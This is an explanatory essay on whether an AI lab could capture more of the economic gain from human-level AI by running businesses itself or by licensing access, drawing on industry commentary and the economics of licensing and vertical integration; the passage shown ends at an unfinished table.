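# Using human-level AI directly or licensing it: how much of the economic gain could a lab capture?

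## What it means to use an AI system directly or to license it

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can earn money from a model in two basic ways. A lab can license the model, or sell access to it, by charging other people a fee to use it and build businesses on it. Or the lab can use the model directly, giving nobody else access and making money from what it produces, such as a computer program, a new drug or a profitable trade. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have so far earned their money mostly by selling access in some form.

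A lab with a weak model has little choice between using it directly and licensing it. A system that tidies up emails is worth a little to each of millions of office workers, but there is no industry built around that task for the lab to take over. Human-level AI, meaning an AI system that can do most paid cognitive work about as well as a skilled person, could do much of the work of the firms that would pay for access to it. A lab that owned such a system could license it to hedge funds and software companies, or it could start its own hedge fund and write competing software. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which option would pay better and how much of the gain the lab could keep in either case.

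### The range of arrangements

Most real arrangements sit somewhere between the two pure cases. The plainest form of licensing is the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and pays by use. From there a lab can move step by step into other lines of business:

| Arrangement | What the customer gets | What the lab earns |
|---|---|---|
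| API access | Use of the model inside the customer's own software | A fee for each unit of text processed |
| The lab's own applications | A finished product built on the model, such as a chatbot or a coding tool | Subscriptions, usage fees, advertising |
| Fees tied to results | Use of the model, with a different bill | A payment per outcome, or a percentage of costs saved |
| Royalties or equity in customers | Use of the model for a venture of the customer's own | A cut of sales, or shares in the company |
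| Businesses the lab owns | A drug, a program or a service, with no access to the model | The whole profit or loss of the business |
| Use only inside the lab | Nothing for now | Better models or lower costs later |

A lab that sells API access charges by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. The price per token is the same whether the model is helping to settle a million-dollar contract dispute or writing a birthday message, so the lab doesn't need to know what business its customers are in.

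By selling its own applications, a lab enters one new business, software, and competes with some of its API customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, competes with coding tools that other firms have built on Anthropic's API. In *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay on how labs might stay profitable, Narayanan and Kapur note that ChatGPT rather than the API has long accounted for most of OpenAI's revenue, while Anthropic in early 2026 still depended mainly on its API. They also describe a more ambitious product, the "digital worker", an AI agent that works within a customer's team and accumulates knowledge of how the company runs. Their example is Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, which they call perhaps the first release of this kind from a major AI company. This is still a form of licensing because the customer decides what the agent works on, though the product looks more like labour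 than software.

A lab might tie its fees to results, for example by charging for each support request that its system resolves. This changes how the customer is billed, but the customer still runs the business. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that such pricing will spread soon, because the lab would have to measure outcomes inside the customer's company and both sides could game the count. Customers would pack several problems into one request, and the lab would close requests without fixing anything. Royalties and equity tie the lab's income to the success of the customer's whole venture. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, expected agreements based on intellectual property as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery and financial modelling.

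A lab uses its AI system directly when it runs the system in a business it owns. It licenses the system when an outside firm decides what to do with it and can switch to another lab. Under direct use, outsiders see only the product. Partial ownership blurs the line a little. A lab with 5% of a drug company's shares is still a licensor, though it also gains when the company does well, while a lab with all the shares owns a drug company. A lab could also combine the two arrangements by selling access to last year's model and keeping this year's for its own trading desk.

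A lab that uses its system only internally restricts access the most, but it does not enter an outside industry. The system writes the lab's code and runs its experiments. The lab makes any money from this work later, when it finds some other way to sell the improved result.

### Value created and value captured

Suppose one person in a village owns a snowplough. Clearing a drive is worth $50 to the household and costs the owner $10 in fuel and time, so each cleared drive creates $40 of value. If the owner charges $30, the owner captures $20 and the household keeps the other $20. Then a neighbour buys a plough too, and the two undercut each other until the price is $12. Each cleared drive still creates $40 of value, but whoever clears it now captures only $2 and must pay for the plough out of that.

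Value capture here means the share of the gain from a technology that its owner keeps as profit. This share can collapse even if the technology remains just as useful. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create enormous value, but think it is an open question whether labs can capture even a small percentage of it.

The $10 in the example is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit once the equipment is in place. For a lab, training the model is like buying the plough, and the computing power used to answer one more request is like the fuel. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described the cost of training as high and the marginal cost of running the model as very low. Friar put OpenAI's cost of delivering useful output, for at least some work, at cents per million tokens. A million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. A long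 task for an AI agent can use far more tokens than a short answer, so the marginal cost of a finished task varies widely.

Direct use and licensing compete for computing power, which Friar called the scarcest resource in AI, when it runs short. If every chip is busy, the true cost of serving a customer includes whatever else the lab could have done with that chip, such as running a business of its own or training the next model.

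The snowplough owner needs little besides the plough and a road, but most industries require much more. A system might design a promising molecule in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to test it on patients, get a regulator's permission, manufacture it and persuade doctors to prescribe it. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the factories, customers, data, permits and capital that a technology needs before it can earn anything. Labs lack some of these even in office software, which requires no factory. Narayanan and Kapur point out that much of the business data a lab would want is in established systems such as Salesforce and SAP, largely out of the lab's reach, and that larger technology companies already have the customer relationships. A lab that licenses its system can rely on the customer's complementary assets, while a lab that uses the system directly has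 to buy them, build them or do without.

### Three meanings of "most economic gains"

A claim that a lab could capture "most economic gains" by using its AI directly can mean at least three things, which differ enormously in size.

The claim may be that more than half of the profit the lab could make from its system would come from using it directly. This compares direct use with licensing and does not count what the rest of the economy gains.

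A claim about the gain from using AI directly may be about a single industry. It would then mean that a lab that went into drug development or securities trading, for example, would end up with most of the profit in that field, at the expense of the firms already there.

The claim that a lab could capture most of the gain may instead be about the whole economy. The total gain then includes the added profits of every other firm that benefits, any rise in wages, and the savings of everyone who pays less for software or medicine. To capture most of it, the lab would have to keep more than half of everything human-level AI adds.

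A lab can earn most of its profit from direct use, and most of the profit in one field, while capturing a small share of the gain to the economy. In a hypothetical example, the system adds $12 trillion a year to world output, about a tenth of the present total. The lab earns $600 billion in annual profit, $450 billion from its own businesses and $150 billion from selling access. One of its businesses is a trading firm that makes $50 billion in a field whose total profit is $80 billion. Direct use then supplies 75% of the lab's profit, and the lab earns more than 60% of the profit in trading. The lab would be the most profitable company in history, but it would have captured only 5% of the gain to the economy.

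An argument can be right about the lab's own profit but badly wrong about the whole economy. Past innovators generally kept only a small share of the value their inventions created, which also counts against the claim about the economy.

A lab with no serious rivals might charge so much for access that it captured a very large share of the economy-wide gain without owning any outside business. Showing that a lab would become immensely rich therefore does not by itself show that direct use would be the reason. A lab could also win most of the profit in an industry and still earn less than it would have by licensing. If it took the market by cutting prices, it would hold a large share of a smaller total profit, and it might have earned more by selling access to all the firms it drove out.

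### How large the sums are

The world economy produced $118.2 trillion of goods and services in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the data tables that accompany its forecasts. The April edition projected $126.3 trillion for 2026. The Fund's October forecast was above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

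Roughly half of world output goes to people for their work. The United Nations' development-goals progress page, *Reduced inequalities*, puts labour's share at 52.6% in 2025. The measure covers wages, benefits and employers' social contributions, plus the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their labour (Our World in Data, *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, 2026). Multiplying that share by the IMF's output figure for 2025 gives about $62 trillion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two sources may weight countries differently. It also includes the pay of bricklayers, farmhands and nurses, much of whose work is physical, so the pay for cognitive work alone is some trillions of dollars lower.

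The revenue of a leading lab is still tiny compared with these totals. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four such quarters would make $68 billion, or about 0.05% of world output and 0.1% of world labour income. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and charges for an employee donation programme, was 15%.

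These percentages may not stay small, because revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, so it grew about twelvefold in twelve months. Another ninefold rise would bring it to around 1% of today's world labour income. However, growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

People in the industry tend to compare the potential market for AI with labour income. Narayanan and Kapur observe that a company selling digital workers has the economy's entire spending on labour as its potential market, which is far larger than firms' budgets for information technology. Vipra and Korinek had gone further in 2023, suggesting that the potential market might be the whole economy. But a potential market is only a loose upper bound on what a lab could earn. If a system can do a $60,000 job with $2,000 of computing power, and several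 labs offer one, the price of that job may fall much closer to $2,000 than to $60,000. Most of the gain would then go to the employer or its customers rather than to the labs.

### Four views on which course pays

On the direct-use view, a lab with a long enough lead would earn more by running businesses itself than by selling access to the firms it could displace. The lead is the time before a rival has a system about as good. On the licensing view, the lab would do better to collect fees from the many firms that already own the complementary assets. On the competition view, rival systems would push prices down so far that a lab would keep little of the gain either way. On the research view, a lab's most valuable use of human-level AI is building better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale prospectus, takes this to be Anthropic's core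 business plan.

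## The case for using the system instead of selling access

*More money with less risk*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI, makes an early case for direct use. The post, probably written in 2023, argues that anyone with a uniquely powerful model should sell the things it makes and keep the model to themselves. It opens by pointing out that OpenAI was charging about 100,000 times less for a line of code than a professional programmer in the United States.

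### The price of a line of code

A fast programmer who types 400 lines of working code in an eight-hour day, at $100 an hour, costs $800 a day, or $2 a line. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*. A line of 40 characters is about 10 tokens, so 1,000 tokens make 100 lines and each line cost $0.00002. The programmer therefore cost about 100,000 times as much per line as the model.

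This example is now dated. OpenAI introduced that price on 1 March 2023 (The Decoder, 2023), and the model was a weak programmer. The author admitted that its code was less reliable than a professional's and that it was hard to use on large projects. A commenter who programmed with ChatGPT estimated a speed gain of less than 10%. The post was about what a company should do once it had a model without these faults.

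Models have since come much closer to that. Coding agents such as Claude Code edit files and run tests themselves, and they often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But an agent also reads and discards a lot of text for every line it keeps, so the earlier calculation no longer works. If an agent uses 1,000 tokens for each line that ends up in the program, at a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, a line costs half a cent. The programmer is then still 400 times as expensive, down from 100,000 times.

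The gap is worth most to a seller who can still charge close to the old price. If every software firm can buy code at half a cent a line, most of the saving will go to their customers, as it did with the rival snowploughs. A lab that keeps the model to itself can charge a little less than the human firms and take the rest of the gap as profit. The post suggested operating as a software contractor, on the grounds that such firms charge $100,000 to $200,000 for a simple mobile app, though a commenter thought even $40,000 was too much for a basic one. With a really good model, the lab could then build competitors to the products of Adobe, Salesforce and SAP, or to Google's search engine.

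The author applied the same reasoning to other fields, claiming that a drug would be more profitable than a general drug designer, that more people want a house than a house-building robot, and that a consultancy that reorganised factories would earn more than software for doing so. The author gave no calculations to support these claims. The number of buyers is also a poor guide to profit, since more people buy bread than ovens, but oven makers don't usually do better by opening bakeries.

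The post's argument about imitation is better. Selling a general service shows everyone what is possible and encourages copycats, including open-source ones that could destroy the lab's market. Customers who see only a finished app or drug learn much less about the system behind it. The author also expected a lab that withheld its model to face less misuse and less legal liability.

Start-ups were getting related advice at about the same time. *Sell doing the job instead of selling software licenses* (Torstensson, 2023) took up a slogan from Sarah Tavel, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, who told AI start-ups to sell work rather than software. Torstensson, also a venture investor, thought that selling finished work would probably earn significantly more than licensing software, though the business would be harder to run. But a start-up can follow this advice with a model it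 rents from a lab, and the lab can follow it while still renting the model to everyone else. The lab would have reason to refuse access only if other people's access reduced what it earns.

### Advantages that shrink when shared

Abramovitch (2026) argues in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* that in trading and some other fields, the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. When a second firm gets the edge, the total profit shrinks, and the two firms split what is left.

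In an example from the comment thread under the essay, a trader finds that bitcoin sells for 1% more on one exchange than on another, and that $100 million of bitcoin a year can be traded at that gap. If a coin costs $100,000 on the cheaper exchange, the trader can buy it there and sell it for $101,000 on the other. By doing this with a thousand coins a year, the trader makes $1 million before fees.

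Now the trader tells someone else. To win some of the business, the newcomer offers slightly more on the cheap exchange and accepts slightly less on the dear one, and the gap narrows to perhaps 0.5%. The volume is still $100 million, so the two of them now make $500,000 in total, or $250,000 each if they share it equally. As more traders arrive the gap heads towards zero. If Abramovitch's rule held exactly, the figures would be:

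| Traders who know | Price gap | Total yearly profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 4 | 0.25% | $250,000 | $62,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The missing money goes to the other people using the exchanges, who now buy and sell at better prices.

On the same figures, selling the secret is a bad deal. The newcomer would pay at most the $250,000 a year they would earn from it. That fee plus the discoverer's own remaining $250,000 comes to at most $500,000, half of what the discoverer would make by keeping the secret. Selling to nine others is worse, since all ten traders together would make only $100,000. If a lab's model is good at finding such gaps and the lab sells access to every hedge fund, the funds will compete away most of the profit that could have paid the lab's fees.

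This is an argument for having only one user, though, and that user doesn't have to be the lab. The discoverer could sell the secret to a single trader, promise to stop trading, and ask for nearly the whole $1 million. A lab could likewise lease its system to one fund. Abramovitch allows for partnerships with other firms, but adds that a lab working alone doesn't have to share any of the value with a customer. So the case for direct use over an exclusive licence depends on how large a share the partner would want, and whether its capital and experience are worth that share.

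The inverse rule is also only an assumption, and in some markets the total falls much more slowly. In Cournot's textbook model of competition, identical firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts. In its simplest version, two firms together earn eight-ninths of a monopolist's profit, and ten earn about a third. But if identical firms compete purely on price, a second firm can eliminate the profit altogether. Some uses of AI involve hardly any rivalry between customers. A hospital that uses a model to write discharge letters saves the same amount of staff time however many other hospitals do the same, so a lab would gain nothing by restricting that use to one hospital.

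A reader in the thread asks why shopping centres rent out units instead of running the shops. Replies defending the essay concede that not every business is like the bitcoin trade, but say that in the few industries where sole access to the best model brings very high profits, a lab should keep that model to itself. The public might still get the second-best model, or one without the abilities that trading needs.

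### Why not charge more for access?

A lab with a valuable model could also raise its prices, but it can't easily tell which customers would pay more, and customers can easily switch to a rival. Abramovitch estimates that many individuals already pay about $2,000 a year to each company they use, that some large firms probably pay over $100 million, and that some customers would pay 10 to 100 times as much as they do. Competitors can distil a leading model and catch up in 6 to 12 months, and many customers would rather pay much less for a slightly weaker model. Direct use avoids the pricing problem, because a lab that trades for itself doesn't have to work out what its intelligence is worth to somebody else.

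In the essay, Abramovitch suggests that the labs may be forced into direct use. He thought that OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise another $250 billion to $500 billion from investors, but very probably not $1 trillion or more, and that neither could easily cut its costs. Commenters disputed this, and one argued that the labs were losing money only because they were buying computing power for future growth, and could become profitable within weeks or months by moving chips from research to serving customers. The accounts so far suggest that the commenter had a point, since Anthropic made an operating profit in the quarter the essay appeared, though it made a loss in the next. A lab that can cover its costs with access fees may still prefer direct use, but only if the new business would earn more than the fees it replaces.

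### Trading in secret

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, wrote in a social media post in March 2026 that financial markets would, almost by definition, be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He predicted that the first lab to have one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could." When people objected, Mollick answered that funds hire many of the smartest Wharton students because the funds can reliably turn merely human intelligence into profits.

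A lab that trades with its own system benefits from secrecy as well as exclusivity. A trader who suspects that the other side knows far more will offer worse terms or refuse to deal. If other traders learned that the lab was using a superhuman system, its profits might fall even though no rival had a copy.

Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange in his weekly newsletter *AI #162*, agreed that secret trading would beat reasonably priced API access in the short term. But he argued that many other things would too, and that a lab with true superintelligence would have far better uses for it than the stock market. He accepts that the lab shouldn't sell access and disputes only that trading is the best alternative.

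Mollick's remark is also about a superhuman system, and human-level AI is a weaker case. Trading firms already employ very able people, so a system that only matched a good analyst would not produce insights that traders lacked. Its advantage would be in numbers and cost, since a lab could run thousands of copies and use them for opportunities too small to justify a salary. That might be worth a lot, but it doesn't follow "almost by definition" from being as good as a person.

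### How the length of the lead changes the answer

In July 2026 the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued that the best strategy depends on how far ahead a lab is. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, Kantrowitz's essay, distinguishes these cases:

| The lab's position | Kantrowitz's advice |
|---|---|
| Long lead, with at most one other lab near it | Sell access to the model at a high markup |
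| Narrow lead | Consider keeping the best model and building products that rivals cannot match |
| No lead, with several labs about level | Sell the best products built on top of the models |

A lab with a large lead has good reason to sell access, because customers with nowhere else to go will pay a great deal for it. A lab with a narrow lead can charge such prices only for some months, until its customers have other suppliers and it is competing on products anyway. It may do better to use those months to launch products that nobody with an older model could build. A lab with no lead gains little by withholding a model that others also have.

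Kantrowitz's advice for a long lead is the opposite of Mollick's prediction, but they are thinking of different markets. A lab far ahead of everyone could charge a thousand hospitals for the same model without making it less useful to any of them, but the model would become less useful to each of a thousand hedge funds if they all used it to chase the same trades. So a long lead favours licensing in markets like healthcare and direct use in markets like trading, and one lab might sensibly do both.

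Kantrowitz put OpenAI and Anthropic in the narrow-lead case, with perhaps five to seven labs at or near the front. He thought they had a good opportunity in software, where established companies have old products and rigid organisations, and he pointed to Claude Code, Claude Design and a new all-in-one ChatGPT app as early moves. The size of the lead is disputed. Mowshowitz had argued a few months earlier that models differ much more in practical usefulness than in test scores, and that labs more than one generation behind were further back than they looked. If he is right, a leading lab has more time to establish its products, but it can also charge more for access in the meantime.

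Withholding the best model would be expensive. Kantrowitz expected it to demolish the labs' API revenue just as they prepared to go public. A rough estimate in a comment on Abramovitch's essay put Anthropic's gross profit at about $22 billion a year, on annualised revenue of $44 billion. Only part of that profit would be at risk, because the estimate includes subscriptions as well as API fees and a lab could keep selling older models. Even so, a defender of the essay guessed that a lab's own trading firm could make "$1B or more" within a year. At $1 billion, a trading firm would make sense as an addition to the API business but not as a replacement for it.

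OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected hoarding in an interview the same week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, calling the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing." Kantrowitz also thought hoarding was unlikely, but expected financial pressure to make it more tempting.

### Paying for the next business with the last one

In the more ambitious version of the direct-use view, a lab would use its profits from one field to enter the next, since running a single trading firm or software company would not give it most of the gains from human-level AI.

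The comments on the LessWrong post contain a small version of this strategy. The post's author described contract programming as an intermediate step, easier and less risky than launching a successful product. It would be even easier for the lab to hire some programmers, give them the model, list them on the freelancing site Upwork and split the profits. Another commenter added that a job for one client might turn into a product for many. An app that earns $40,000 from one company would earn $4 million if a hundred companies bought it, and most of the work would already be done.

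In *The Bridge and the Moat*, Kyars (2026) predicts a related process in two phases. Labs will first earn income from their lead in raw ability, then use it to fund a move into specialised, integrated products. The lead only has to last until the lab has a business that customers would find hard to leave. Labs can sell access during the first phase, though, so this kind of reinvestment doesn't require them to withhold it.

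A lab that used the system itself might start with trading, where profits can come quickly, then move on to software, and later to drugs or manufacturing, where profits take longer. Each business would bring money, data and experienced staff for the next. The profits could also pay for more chips, which might improve the system itself.

A lab may not need the early profits, however. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring of 2026. A trading firm making $1 billion a year would need more than a century to earn that much. A lab with that much money could enter drug development immediately if money were the only obstacle. Reinvesting early profits matters more if investors stop funding the lab, as Abramovitch expected, or if the lab wants to keep its system too secret to show investors what they would be funding.

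If a lab's lead lasts a year and it sets up businesses one at a time, each taking a year, it will enter the second field without an advantage. It can keep expanding only if it keeps renewing its lead, or if its existing businesses are strong enough to support later ones.

### What the view requires

Using the system directly earns a lab more than licensing it only while the lab has an exclusive system and can run a business in a field where that exclusivity is profitable.

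Exclusivity is partly within the lab's control. Mowshowitz lists several ways labs catch up: secrets leak, engineers change employers, rivals study a model's outputs or train on them, and everyone's computing power grows. A lab that refuses access makes it much harder for rivals to study its model's outputs or train on them, but it can't stop its engineers from leaving or its rivals from buying chips. A reader of Abramovitch's essay asked how a business could survive if the whole world could copy it in 12 months. Someone replied in the thread that the lead was nearer to six months and explained why this keeps API prices down, but not how a new business would outlast the lead.

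A short lead is less of a problem in some fields than others. A trading profit is safe once the trade has settled, even if a rival finds the same trade the next day. A patent can protect a drug for years after other labs have caught up, but the lab has to get the drug through trials before it earns anything. A lab can build software quickly, but so can a rival with an equally good model, so the lab would have to win customers who stay. The rivalry argument is therefore strongest in a fairly small part of the economy, where one firm's use of a model directly reduces the model's value to other firms.

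The commenters disagreed most openly about whether a lab could run these businesses. One doubted that AI company executives had the skills to manage a pharmaceutical laboratory, and expected them to start with software because they already understand its specialists. A former quantitative trader answered that a lab could hire the people it lacked, and guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic employed more former quantitative traders than any trading firm did. That answer is reasonable for trading but less convincing for drugs, because the lab would still have to run clinical trials.

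## The case for selling access, and when fees fall short

The owner of a shopping centre could run the shoe shop and the café and keep the profits, but most owners collect rent instead. A reader commenting on Abramovitch's essay made this comparison and asked why an AI lab should be any different.

Suppose a coffee chain would make $150,000 a year before rent from a unit in a shopping centre, and the centre's owner would make $120,000 by running its own coffee shop there. The chain would make more because it buys beans more cheaply and customers know its name. If the owner lets the unit to the chain for $130,000 a year, both do better than if the owner ran the shop itself. A lab that licenses its system is in the owner's position. Its customers know their trades better than it does, and the fee gives it a share of the profit from work it would have done less well itself.

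The same reader saw how the comparison might fail. A coffee chain knows things that a property company doesn't, but a firm that rents a human-level AI system may have no skill that the lab couldn't get from the system. The firm would still own assets such as a brand or a permit, which matter more in some industries than in others. But if skill was the firm's only advantage, specialisation is no longer a reason for the lab to license the system.

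That alone doesn't make direct use the better choice. If the owner could run the café exactly as well as the chain, the unit would be worth $150,000 to either of them, and the owner could ask for nearly all of that in rent without running the café.

### One profit, collected once

Economists studied this question for ordinary monopolies long before AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, many suspected that a company with a monopoly over an input would move into the industries that used it, to earn a second monopoly profit there. The Chicago school, a group of economists and lawyers who were less worried about mergers, replied that the company could not earn a second monopoly profit this way.

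They reason that buyers of the final product will pay only so much, so the owner of the input can raise its price until the firms that use it just break even. At that point the owner has all the profit in the chain, and buying one of those firms would not add to it. Vernon and Graham (1971), in *Profitability of Monopolization by Vertical Integration*, described this as the generally accepted view among economists concerned with mergers, before setting out an exception to it.

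For example, suppose a product's price is P = 100 − Q dollars when the industry sells Q units, so 40 units sell at $60. Many firms can make it for $60 a unit, and competition keeps the price there. One lab has a system that cuts the cost to $40.

If the lab uses the system directly, it can charge just under $60, take the whole market of 40 units and make $20 on each, for a total profit of $800. It can't charge more, because the old firms would come back. Charging less would reduce its profit. At $55, for example, it would sell 45 units at a margin of $15 and earn $675.

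If the lab licenses the system for a royalty of $20 a unit, each firm's cost is $40 plus the royalty, or $60, the same as before. The price stays at $60, the industry sells 40 units, and the lab collects $800. The lab would have earned the same amount by replacing its customers, but with licensing it doesn't need to hire a sales staff.

The general rule comes from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). If an invention cuts the unit cost from c to c′, the royalty r can be at most c − c′, because firms can always go back to the old method. The inventor will charge less than that only if the invention is "drastic", meaning that even an unchallenged monopolist using it would set a price below c. If the system cut the cost to $10, a monopolist would charge $55, below the old cost of $60. The lab would then set a royalty of $45, the industry would sell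 45 units at $55, and the lab would collect $2,025, again the same amount it would earn by making the product itself.

A sole owner with competing customers can therefore capture almost all of the gain through royalties alone. With the $40 system, the price doesn't change, so the lab keeps everything the system adds. With the $10 system, buyers gain about $212 from the lower price, and the lab keeps about nine-tenths of the total.

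The result depends on many assumptions. *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005), a survey of the field, points out that customers must use the input in fixed proportion to what they sell, and that the owner must be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the owner charges a lump sum as well as a price per unit, it must also be able to stop customers from reselling the input. *A Simple Model of Anticompetitive Vertical Integration* (Sandonís and Faulí Oller, 2003) starts from a benchmark with a single supplier, identical final products and contracts that everyone can observe, and shows that the result fails if any one of these conditions is missing.

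Riordan also describes a test of the theory on American railways, some of which had a monopoly on one stretch of a longer route and faced competition on the rest. If a monopolist could collect the whole profit on its own stretch, competition elsewhere on the route would make no difference to the companies shipping goods. But those companies did significantly better on routes with more competition. The owner of the scarce input, the monopoly stretch, therefore wasn't collecting the whole profit, perhaps because regulation held down its prices or because the other railways had some bargaining power.

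### When a flat fee earns nothing

The royalty keeps the price up because every extra unit costs the customer another $20. Suppose the lab can't count units, so it sells the system to several firms for a flat fee. Once they have paid, each can make a unit for $40, and they undercut one another until the price falls to $40. The industry now sells 60 units, but no firm makes a profit, so none could have afforded a fee. Buyers gain $1,000, made up of $800 on the 40 units they were already buying and $200 on the extra 20. The system creates more value than it did under the royalty, but the lab gets none of it.

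Charging API customers by the token doesn't protect a lab from this problem, because the bill depends on how many tokens a customer uses, not on how much it sells. A software company pays once for the tokens that write a program and can then sell any number of copies. The same goes for a drug molecule or a trading rule. Relative to the customer's sales, the token bill behaves much more like a flat fee than a royalty. A royalty on sales, of the sort that Friar expected in drug discovery, would solve this, though the lab would have to check its customers' books.

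The lab could instead grant an exclusive licence, as the bitcoin trader could, and ask for nearly the whole $800. But the licensee has to believe it will remain the only one. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, explain why it might doubt this. Once the first buyer has paid, the seller can make more money by supplying a second, and the first buyer bears the loss. A buyer who foresees this won't pay the full monopoly profit.

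The temptation depends on how customers compete. If they compete purely on price, a second licensee would earn nothing and so would pay nothing. But if they choose quantities, as in Cournot's model, a second licence is worth buying. In the example with the $40 system, the figures are:

| Firms with the system | Price | Profit of each, before any fee | Most the lab could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
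| 1 | $60 | $800 | $800 |
| 2 | $60 | $400 | $800 |
| 3 | $55 | $225 | $675 |
| 5 | $50 | $100 | $500 |
| 9 | $46 | $36 | $324 |

If the first firm pays $800 for what it thinks is an exclusive licence, the lab can still sell a second one for $400. The lab then has $1,200 and the first firm has lost $400. A firm that expects the lab to keep selling until nine firms have the system will offer $36. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, compare this problem to that of a patent holder who can't promise to stop issuing licences, or a franchise chain that might open another branch across the street. They find that the seller loses more when it has more potential customers and when those customers' products are closer substitutes.

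Hart and Tirole's solution is for the seller to merge with one of the buyers. Any unit the seller supplies to another buyer then lowers its own profit, so it no longer has an incentive to supply them. An exclusive contract might have the same effect, but Hart and Tirole give reasons to doubt that a buyer could enforce one. The buyer may not be able to see whom else the seller supplies, an outside customer might pass the product on, and courts have often been hostile to exclusive deals.

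The first two worries apply fairly well to AI. A hedge fund with an exclusive licence can't inspect the requests reaching the lab's data centres. And if the lab sells a general model to thousands of other companies, one of them may build a trading tool on it and sell that to the fund's rivals.

Riordan describes a laboratory game in which Martin, Norman and Snyder tested this model on people. Sellers who dealt privately with each buyer found it hard to hold back supply, and sellers who owned one of the buyers did better. But buyers often turned down offers that left them very little profit, so even a sole seller couldn't take all of it.

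A lab is partly protected from the same temptation because it deals with its customers year after year, and a reputation for breaking promises would be expensive. It can also publish one price list for everybody. Rey and Tirole note that a seller that must give later buyers the same terms as earlier ones finds it easier to keep its price up, because it can't offer secret discounts. These protections are weaker for large private contracts, because other customers don't see the terms.

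Flat fees can still work well in an industry with only a few firms. Suppose that only two firms can make the product, each at a cost of $60 a unit, and that they choose how much to produce. With a royalty of $20, they sell about 27 units in total and the lab collects $533. With a flat fee, each firm makes $400 before paying the fee if both have the system, while a firm that refuses it when its rival accepts makes only $44. Each firm will therefore pay up to $356 for the system, so the lab collects $711. More generally, Kamien and Tauman (1986) found in *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent* that an outside inventor earns more from a fixed fee than from a royalty when it sells to a few producers of the same product. In their model, only a drastic invention goes to a single licensee.

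How much a firm will pay for a licence thus depends on who else has one. Katz and Shapiro (1986) conclude in *How to License Intangible Property* that an ordinary price is not the most profitable way for a research lab to sell to competing firms. Ino (2009) points out in *Impact of Licensing Schemes on the Private Value of a Patent* that royalties are common in practice despite the theoretical case for fixed fees. Uncertainty may be part of the reason, since few firms would pay a large sum in advance for a system whose value to their own business they can't yet judge.

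### When customers can do the rest more cheaply

The lab may operate less efficiently than its customers. If its other costs, such as distribution and customer service, are $5 a unit higher than theirs, its total cost is $45 a unit and it makes $15 on each. Direct use then earns $600, compared with $800 from royalties. If its other costs were $20 a unit higher, direct use would earn nothing.

This is the shopping-centre argument again. For human-level AI, the question is whether the $5 comes from skill or from something an AI system can't supply. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of an influential 1986 paper, Teece explains innovators' profits largely by their access to complementary assets. Some of these are generic, such as a factory that can make any running shoe. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops Mazda needed for its unusual rotary engine.

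If an invention is hard to copy and needs only generic assets, Teece thinks a licence may well be enough. His example is Universal Oil Products, a research company that developed refining processes for the oil industry. If the assets are specialised, someone has to spend money on equipment that will be worthless if the partners fall out, and the innovator may do better to own it. A bank that rebuilt its whole back office around one lab's system would have little bargaining power when the contract came up for renewal, so it might refuse to rebuild or ask for a much lower fee. Specialised assets can therefore favour direct use even when the customer would run them better, though the lab then has to find the money and people to build them.

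The lab would have to do this in every industry it wanted to enter. In *Profiting from Enabling Technologies?*, Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021) extend Teece's framework to technologies with uses in many fields, including some AI algorithms. They argue that an innovator usually captures a smaller share of the value from such a technology than from a narrow one, because no firm has the complementary assets for every field.

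They give the example of Echelon, a Silicon Valley start-up that launched a general networking technology in 1990 to automate buildings, factories, homes, transport and utilities all at once. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standard, but the company sold for just $45 million in 2018. This is evidence against a lab trying to run businesses everywhere, but it should also worry a licensor, because other firms adopted Echelon's technology on a huge scale and Echelon still kept very little of the value.

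### When the only customer is a monopolist

In the original example, many firms compete for the lab's system. Suppose instead that a single firm controls the industry. It makes the product for $60 a unit, charges $80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of $400. The lab's system would cut the firm's cost to $10 a unit.

If the lab charges a royalty of r per unit, the monopolist's unit cost is 10 + r and it sells (90 − r)/2 units. The lab's income is r(90 − r)/2, which is highest when r is $45. The monopolist then charges $77.50 and sells 22.5 units, and the lab collects $1,012.50. If the lab entered the market itself, it would charge $55 and earn $2,025, because the monopolist couldn't match that price at its old cost.

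| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Lab's income | Monopolist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
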